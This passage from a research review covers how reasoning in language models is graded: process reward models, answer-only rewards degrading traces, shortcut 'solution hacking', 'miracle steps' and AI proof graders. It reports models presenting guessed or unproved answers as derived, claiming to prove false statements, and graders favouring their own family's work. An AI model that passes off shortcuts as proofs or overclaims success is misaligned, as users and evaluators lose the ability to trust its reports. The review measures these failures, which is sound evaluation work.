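| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three PRMs in opposite orders. Their best-of-8 scores are within a point of each other, and all are below the 66.2% that a majority vote scored, but their scores for finding errors differ widely. A developer who compared the PRMs only by the answers they selected could easily have shipped the one that was worst at finding errors.

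Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which a PRM can tolerate without lowering its best-of-8 score. They also found that many existing PRMs often gave their lowest step score to the line with the final answer, which suggests that these models had shifted towards grading outcomes.

Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 74.0, higher than the 68.2 of the PRM trained on human labels. On olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 against 44.3, although all the human labels came from the easier MATH dataset. It accepted only 54% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 86%. Such mistakes are to be expected with rollout labels, because all eight rollouts from a good step may fail on a hard problem,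 and the step then gets a 0.

Zhang and colleagues partly repaired the labels by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the full set labeled by the judge. *SCAN* (2025), which studies the noise in rollout labels, reports that PRMs quickly overfit to that noise, so adding more rollout-labeled data stops helping.

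### Why DeepSeek stopped grading steps

Some of the researchers behind *Math-Shepherd* worked at DeepSeek, and the company tried PRMs again early in the development of its R1 model before abandoning them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, recounts the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to tell what counts as one step and whether an intermediate step is correct. A PRM that supplies the reward is also prone to being gamed, and then needs retraining to keep up.

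The first two reasons apply to evaluation as well as to training. Lightman and colleagues had taught their model to write one step per line and could pay people to judge each step. Neither condition holds for a long trace that tries several approaches and abandons most of them. However, the reasons come from DeepSeek's experience, not from a published comparison like the matched experiment of 2023.

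R1's training included measures that shaped the trace, but none of them checked whether a particular step was correct. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes collecting thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and using them at the start of training. Imitating good traces is a form of step training in the sense of Uesato and colleagues. The developers also rewarded traces for keeping to one language, and accepted a slight loss of accuracy in return. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they added learned reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, once the model's reasoning was well established.

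### What answer rewards do to the trace

If training rewards only the answer, the reasoning trace can change in any way that does not make the answer worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines this with two measures of the trace, taken before and after training.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures whether the model's answer depends on what it has written. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens (words or parts of words), make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with the probability p_T after the full trace of T tokens, and average over all the cut-off points:

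CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it starts to reason, and that probability never changes, CIR is zero and the trace had no effect.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, then give the trace to a second model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

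The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle with answers that a program can check. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to write. To check this, the researchers trained the model again without letting it reason. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well without reasoning. On the others, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The researchers also trained other models on the same tasks, and in an extreme case, a small Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up with "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt, as its whole trace.

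CIR and SR both rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Both also rose on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Answer rewards seem to improve reasoning traces when the model needs them to answer correctly, and to let them get worse when it doesn't.

Neither measure is a step grade, however, because a trace can lead clearly to an answer, and determine it, while being wrong. The researchers give such a case as an example of the clearer traces that MATH training produced. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a tilted square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of those corners lie outside the region,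 but the triangle's area also happens to be 4.5.

The researchers found two ways to restore CIR and SR. For eight tasks on which both had fallen almost to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on a few traces written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and then applied the usual answer rewards. With 64 such traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. The second method, which needed no expert traces, was to add either CIR or SR to the answer reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model might earn a high SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

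### Using both grades in training

The simplest way to combine the grades is to add a PRM's average step score to the reward for a right answer. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Beyond Correctness*. The model averaged 47.3% across five mathematics tests, compared with 49.9% when trained with answer rewards alone, and its solutions grew long and repetitive. With a small Llama model, whose style differed more from the PRM's training data, the average fell from 23.6% to 15.7%.

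Their alternative uses the PRM to choose which solutions to learn from and bases the reward only on the answer key. The model writes more solutions than it needs, and a program sorts them into right and wrong. Training keeps the right solutions with the highest average step scores, along with either a random selection of the wrong ones or those with the lowest scores, and balances the two groups as far as possible. Because the PRM's score isn't part of the reward, the model gains less by inflating it. The version that filters both groups reached 51.7% on the Qwen model. On Llama it scored slightly below answer rewards alone, while filtering only the right solutions raised the average to 25.4%.

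The effect on reasoning was smaller. Before training, Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged that 26% of the Qwen model's correct answers contained flawed reasoning. After training, it found flaws in 8% with answer rewards alone and in 6% with the filter. The 26% comes from a separate sample, so the size of the fall is a rough estimate. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come without step grading. The filter was also imprecise. Discarding the lower-scored half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

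Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, suspect that existing PRMs are too similar to answer grades to help. They had human raters, assisted by programs, judge the steps of solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then compared these judgements with the scores of two PRMs. The scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions, and sound solutions with an error at the end scored about as badly as solutions that were wrong throughout. One of the PRMs was trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and the shortage of right answers among those labelled solutions may partly explain its scores.

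Wang and colleagues reward stable reasoning as well as right answers, without using a PRM. They divide a trace into stages, add a little random noise to the model's internal state at the end of each stage, and measure how much the probabilities of its possible answers change. A stage earns more reward if the probabilities change very little. A second term prevents the model from earning this reward with stages that carry no information. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 68.6% to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for answer rewards alone. The method assumes that valid steps are stable, but a model's answer probabilities can be just as stable when its reasoning is wrong. The reported gain is in answer accuracy, so it doesn't show that the reasoning became more valid.

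## Expert checks of solutions with correct answers

Since 2025, several teams have checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers to short-answer problems was valid. They used either subject experts or model judges whose verdicts they compared with those of people. The share of correct answers whose reasoning failed these checks ranges from less than a tenth to about nine tenths, partly because the teams looked for different faults.

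Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes two such faults in the work of one Google model. An olympiad problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten tries. Each time, it sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then argued abstractly that a third attempt must succeed. The argument is wrong because a diagonal line of monsters defeats that plan. The problem was public before the model's training data ended, so the model may have remembered the answer. On another problem, the model sometimes worked out a quantity for small values of n and extrapolated to the correct formula without showing that it holds for larger n.

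The snail solution is *unsound*, because it relies on a false statement or an invalid inference. The extrapolated formula is *unproved*, because the model's statements do not establish the answer, even if they are all true. A solution can also be *off-target*, meaning that it establishes the answer without using the skill the problem was meant to test.

### A test for shortcuts

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, study what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the right answer by taking a shortcut at an essential step. They ask three questions about a solution:

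- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was meant to test?
- Does it bypass the intended skill, rather than exercise that skill in another legitimate way?
- Does the reasoning merely show that a candidate answer fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is the answer?

A solution that guesses an answer and tests it can pass or fail an expert check, depending on whether it rules out the alternatives. In one chemistry problem, a model derived an equation relating the masses in an unknown salt, tried iron as the metal, and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count this as legitimate. In another problem, a model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass. The answer was right, but the model hadn't proved it, because it never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which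 would have excluded them.

The solution in Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is harder to fault. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues say that this fails on all three questions, the last because the model checked only that its candidate gives the right product. But that check is enough. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six consecutive primes with that product must be the answer, and the solution is sound if the arithmetic is correct, even though it is off-target.

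These faults affect trust differently. An unsound method that worked once by luck will usually fail on the next problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even when the answer is right, such a method can do harm if someone reuses its steps, for instance in teaching or debugging. An unproved answer is as reliable as the model's guesses, which can be quite good. An off-target solution gives a user no reason to doubt the answer, but the test score overstates the model's ability at the intended skill, which matters on problems with too many candidates to search.

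Most of the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues report seem to be unproved rather than off-target. Numerical search, the method in the primes example, accounts for 9% of the shortcuts in mathematics and about 1% in physics and chemistry. Formulas that the model stated without deriving make up 44% in mathematics and 66% in physics, and guessed answers make up 60% in chemistry. This breakdown is rough, because an early version of the judge agreed with experts about the type of shortcut in only 48% of the solutions that both had flagged.

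### How common the shortcuts are

To calibrate their judge, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One expert read each solution without knowing how the early judge had classified it, and later reviewed the label. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions. That figure is not an estimate of how common shortcuts are, because the team included extra solutions that the early judge had flagged, and the sample also contained wrong answers.

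The final judge is a majority vote of the same three models, and no model judges its own work. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. These are shares of all solutions, right or wrong, although the definition of solution hacking covers only right answers. The harder sets also include work by weaker models. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates on the harder sets are 16.1% and 26.3%, so they still rise with difficulty.

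The share of credited answers that were flagged ranges from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. The table shows six of these models, and its last two columns are derived from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as shortcuts | Accuracy of flagged solutions | Accuracy of unflagged solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 46% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 26% | 47% |
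| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 21% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 9% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 7% | 14% |

Ren and colleagues write that the share of credited answers with shortcuts grows steeply as models weaken, but most of the growth comes from the two weakest models. The share is 19% for GPT-5.2, which is less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5. Gemini's low share may partly reflect the voting rule. Gemini was on the judging panel, so its solutions were flagged only if both remaining judges agreed, while two votes out of three were enough for models outside the panel.

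The last two columns matter more to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. A flagged solution by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 was about as likely to be right as an unflagged one, so the flag would not have helped a user spot wrong answers. For the other four models, flagged solutions were right about half as often as unflagged ones, or less. Some of that gap may be because models use shortcuts on the problems that are hardest for them.

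### Are the rates lower bounds?

The judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified (63 of 103), and Ren and colleagues therefore describe all their rates as lower bounds. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean (32 of 190). With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 30% of solutions contain shortcuts. Above that level the judge reports too few, and below it too many. If the true rate were 20%, the judge would report

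0.20 × 61% + 0.80 × 17% ≈ 26%

For most models, the judge flagged less than 30% of credited answers, so the flagged share could be too high. However, the judge cannot be wrongly flagging 17% of clean solutions everywhere, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems. Ren and colleagues also corrected the estimates separately, using the experts' verdicts on solutions that the early judge had flagged or passed. This raised the estimates for the three strongest models in every subject, for example from 13% to about 22% in physics. The correction supports the lower-bound claim for all solutions to hard problems taken together, but does not settle whether the claim holds for solutions with correct answers alone.

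### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues next tested instructions that forbid shortcuts and let the model reply that it cannot solve the problem rigorously. Without that option, they argue, a model might hide a shortcut rather than admit failure. Of the four versions they tried, the strictest requires the model to name its method before it starts and then to mark each key step as derived or guessed.

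According to the paper's introduction, the strictest version cut accuracy on a challenging set of mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems. The mathematics figures in the detailed results are different, with accuracy falling from 52.8% to 44.0% and the share of correct, shortcut-free answers from 41.8% to 40.6%. Across mathematics, physics and chemistry, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the share of correct, shortcut-free answers from 34.7% to 31.3%. In every version, most of the lost accuracy had come from answers that the judge attributed to shortcuts.

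Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could not have derived those answers, since otherwise blocking the shortcuts should have produced more proper derivations. But on olympiad-level mathematics, one of the milder versions raised the share of right answers without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%, so a shortcut does not always mean that the model lacks the skill. On physics, the strictest version also made models give up on problems they could solve, and the share of right answers without shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The judge also misses about two shortcuts in five, so a model that became better at disguising them would appear to have improved.

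### Sudden leaps to the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked more closely at how bad reasoning leads to right answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for right answers only. Four annotators then studied solutions in which the model reached the right answer to a competition problem through flawed reasoning. The table lists their six types of fault. Its last column adds the distinction between unsound and unproved solutions, which is not part of their scheme.

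| Fault | Example | Count | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 | Unproved |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | Unsound |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for all n | 21 | Unproved |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 | Either |
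| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 | Unproved |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 | Unsound |

The most common fault is skipping a step, such as checking that x is not zero, and it is also one of the least worrying. A student might lose a mark for it, but the omission does no harm if x turns out to be 2. Numerical coincidences, where a wrong calculation still gives the right answer, are more serious. In a typical case, a model calculates a probability as 9/20 when it is 7/22, but the question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 either way.

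In a miracle step, the right expression appears without any valid derivation. On a problem that required finding all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model failed twice, then wrote down the correct pair, checked it only for n = 1, and wrote that it was the only solution. To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. On one of the tests, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

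Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembers some answers from its training data, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, miracle steps are a reason to trust the model less on new problems, where a remembered answer doesn't help.

Larger models made the same kinds of error. The team tested four of them on 32 questions for which the small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the correct answer. Reviewers found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary test, because these questions were chosen for their tendency to produce flawed reasoning.

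The researchers then replaced the reward for correct answers with a score from 0 to 10 based on a marking scheme for each problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the chance of at least one correct, properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell by 71%, while irrelevant errors became more common, perhaps because the solutions were longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, scored the data used to train the reward model, and judged the final solutions, so part of the gain could reflect biases in its grading. However, the team found that Gemini's verdicts closely matched human ones and did not favour the new model.

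### Inequalities with every step checked

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark that shows how large the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning can become when the answer is much easier to find than the proof. The test set has 200 new problems written by olympiad medallists. Each asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions.

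A simple example is the problem of finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C cannot be more than 2. The answer is 2, but a solver who stops here has not shown that the inequality holds with C = 2 for other values of a and b. The missing step is that (√a − √b)² is never negative, which rearranges to a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

Sheng and colleagues use one model judge for the answer and four for the steps. Each step judge checks for one kind of error: conclusions drawn from a few examples (91% agreement with human labels on development solutions), gaps in the logic (96%), unjustified approximations (96%) or miscalculations (71%). A solution has to pass all of them, so a false alarm from any one judge is enough to reject it.

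Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed every step check. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. Across all models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% generalised from examples, while only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. Most failed solutions were therefore unproved rather than plainly false. Some gaps may be omissions from the write-up, since reasoning models work through much of a problem before they write the solution that the judges read.

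Newer models did better, though not all of them. The most recent on IneqMath's public leaderboard date from August 2025.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all steps pass | Right answers that fail a step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89% |

Grading only answers would put these models in exactly the wrong order for proving inequalities. The original paper also concluded that longer reasoning brought limited gains, which was too pessimistic for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every check on 6.0% of the problems when limited to 10,000 tokens and on 43.5% when limited to 30,000. At the lower limit, it mostly ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

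### Why the rates differ

The rise from 2.2% to 37.4% suggests that harder problems leave more room for bad reasoning, but difficulty is not the only factor. PHYBench, a physics test whose answers are often long formulas, is among the hardest sets Ren and colleagues used, but it had the lowest shortcut rate, at 16%. The mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had the highest, at 42%. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. In the formula for P(sound | right), a guessable answer raises g, the chance that an unsound solution succeeds.

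A yes-or-no verdict is even easier to get right without finding the defect. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) asks models whether a piece of hardware code contains a bug, so a reviewer that rejects everything catches every bug. Two judge models, with a third to settle disagreements, examined the explanations for 1,309 correct detections, and a person checked every explanation the judges labelled false. Most explanations identified the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained the bug in only 41% of the faulty designs.

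The rates also depend on what each study counts as a flaw. Mang and colleagues count errors that do not affect the answer, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators ignore minor errors. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 evaluations of visual puzzles, but this includes wrong answers with sound reasoning. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, which their judge had already sorted by whether they used shortcuts. The checker found errors in 85% of the solutions with shortcuts and 53% of those without. An evaluator who counts every flagged step would therefore reject more than half of the solutions that Ren and colleagues accept.

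Finally, the rates depend on which solutions the researchers selected and which total they divided by. The 35% from the expert labels comes from a sample with extra suspected shortcuts, and the 48% for o4-mini comes from questions that had already misled another model. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 154 right answers (16%) had flawed reasoning, but those 24 are only 10% of all the solutions in the study. An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a right answer needs the rate of flawed reasoning among right answers, on problems chosen without regard to whether models reason badly about them.

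## Grading complete mathematical proofs

In Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), contestants are given positive integers k and d and must prove that, for every large enough odd number n, the base-2n digits of nᵏ are all greater than d. Because the problem states the conclusion, graders can assess only the argument.

Some proof problems also have an answer. Problem 5 of the same contest asks for every k that makes a certain expression a whole number for all n. The answer is the even numbers, which a solver can guess from a few small cases, but olympiad graders give most of the marks for proving it. They mark each problem out of 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the scale to four grades: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for anything else.

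### From right answers to valid proofs

In early 2025, the best models matched top human contestants on the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the USAMO, which requires full proofs. Each model tried each of the six problems four times, and two experts with olympiad experience marked every solution. The best model, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models scored below 5%. Even when their solutions failed, the models almost always claimed success, often after calling a crucial step trivial or extending a pattern from small cases.

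USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from having to write a proof. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of 5,062 proofs by six models that 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds labelled correct or incorrect. For one part of it, they took 112 competition problems with short answers, kept only solutions that reached the right answer, and had the judges check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the right answer about equally often, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

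Luong and colleagues found a larger drop with IMO-Bench, their set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One test has 400 short-answer problems, which experts altered so that models could not rely on memory. Another has 60 proof problems, half of them in an advanced set, and human experts graded the solutions. The scores date from August and September 2025.

| Model | Short answers | Advanced proofs |
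|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |

The advanced proof problems are also harder on average, which explains part of the fall. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on answers, while o3 earned more than five times as many marks as DeepSeek-R1 for proofs. Scores on familiar problems could also be misleading. A stronger version of Grok 4 scored 76.2% on the 2025 USAMO problems in the advanced set and 11.1% on the set's 18 new problems, which Luong and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

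These scores are out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models that received 30 out of 42 from the official graders at that year's IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). The best AI systems had scored 35 the year before, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

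For the best models, the gap between answer and proof scores has closed on contest problems. It remains for some other models, and a new gap appears when the statement to prove is false. The MathArena team took theorems from the abstracts of new papers, changed them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it.

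| Model | Short-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on short answers and 21 points lower on proofs, but six problems are too few to rank the models reliably. The last column matters more to a researcher. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, yet it claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. Contest organisers set only true statements, so a contest score is weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody knows whether the statement is true. A user in that position needs someone or something to check the proof.

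### How a model grades a proof

A model that grades proofs receives the problem, the proof and instructions on what counts as an error. It may also receive a reference solution or a marking scheme that lists the results worth partial credit. It writes an analysis and gives a verdict or a mark. Because the same model can grade the same proof differently each time, evaluators often run it several times and average the marks, take the majority verdict, or pass the proof only if every run passes it.

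Early AI graders gave marks that were far too high. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution for each USAMO problem. OpenAI's o3-mini awarded its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, where the human experts had given 0.9. A newer model, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI models.

By late 2025, AI graders seemed to have become about as accurate as people. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority of five votes. Two human judges who read the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, so even a perfect grader would agree with the labels on only about 95% of proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models on their own proofs, and three were worse at judging those than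 other models' proofs.

High agreement does not prove that a grader follows the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that rejects any proof containing the word "triangle", accepts any other proof containing a row of three dashes, and rejects the rest. The rule graded 65% of the same test correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with dashes.

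Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a small model to grade proofs. On a harder set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% after training. On solutions to short-answer problems, where style gave no clue to correctness, that share rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the model had mostly learned to spot badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

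A grader can also be good at ranking models and poor at judging single proofs. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reference solutions and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, its average marks on the advanced proof set correlated at 0.93 with the experts' averages. When the team asked models to sort individual proofs into the four grades without the solutions or guidelines, the best, o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many errors, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one proof is valid.

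Newer graders are more accurate. For the 2026 USAMO, a jury of three models marked the solutions and people then reviewed every mark.

| Solutions by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

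As a grader, GPT-5.4 came within a point of the reviewed marks every time, though this may be partly because the reviewers started from the jury's marks. All three graders were accurate on GPT-5.4's own solutions, which were nearly all correct, but two of them inflated the weakest prover's marks by 12 and 19 points. A grader that is too lenient looks accurate when most of the proofs it marks are good.

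### When correct proofs are rare

Mahdavi and colleagues found the opposite case in November 2025. They had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs that a weaker model, GPT-OSS, wrote for the two hardest problems they used from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed 7 of them. The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. GPT-5 had graded more than 90% of proofs correctly in a standard test.

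With no correct proofs in the sample, the result measures only how often GPT-5 accepts a wrong one, which is 14.6% of the time. What an acceptance is worth then depends on how many of the proofs are correct to begin with. If a share c of them is correct and the grader accepts 95% of those (an assumed figure),

P(correct | accepted) = 0.95c / (0.95c + 0.146(1 − c))

| Share of proofs that are correct | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
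|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 6% |

The grader is equally good in each row, but on an open problem, where almost every attempt fails, most of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

A false acceptance becomes more likely when a system keeps generating proofs until the grader accepts one, because each wrong proof is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. With a 14.6% chance of accepting each wrong proof, and assuming independent errors, the grader has a 96% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong proofs.

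Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither a majority vote of five gradings nor a reference solution solved the problem. If GPT-5's errors had been independent, the majority would have accepted a wrong proof only about 2.5% of the time. The likely explanation is that GPT-5 tended to accept the same wrong proofs repeatedly.

NVIDIA's system had a similar limit at the 2026 IMO. It accepted a proof only if the proof received full marks in all 16 votes from two versions of the model, and three versions then marked each finalist 48 more times. It still estimated its score at about 32 points, while the official score was 30. A separate jury of models, which Moshkov and colleagues ran after the contest, also estimated about 32. Both gave too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the system had not solved and which earned one point each. The other four proofs earned full marks. The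 researchers call this a shared blind spot, and more votes from similar graders would not remove it.

### Cheap graders and strict ones

Two 2026 studies tested whether proof grading needs the most expensive models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders without reference solutions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a grader can't score well by rejecting everything. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models changed their verdicts more often when asked again and accepted more flawed proofs.

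The small models typically failed either by repeating the proof's faulty reasoning and agreeing with it, or by filling a gap with their own argument and then passing the proof as if it had included that argument. One of the researchers' remedies was to tell the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was substantial. Asking a model to check strictly, step by step, caught nearly all the flawed proofs but also made it reject many correct ones. That instruction lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

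In their final method, Naik and colleagues ran the grader 12 times per proof, using eight different instructions, and passed a proof if at least eight runs accepted it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one test set, about level with the frontier models. Because the instructions covered different kinds of error, the runs are less likely to miss the same errors than 12 runs with the same instructions.

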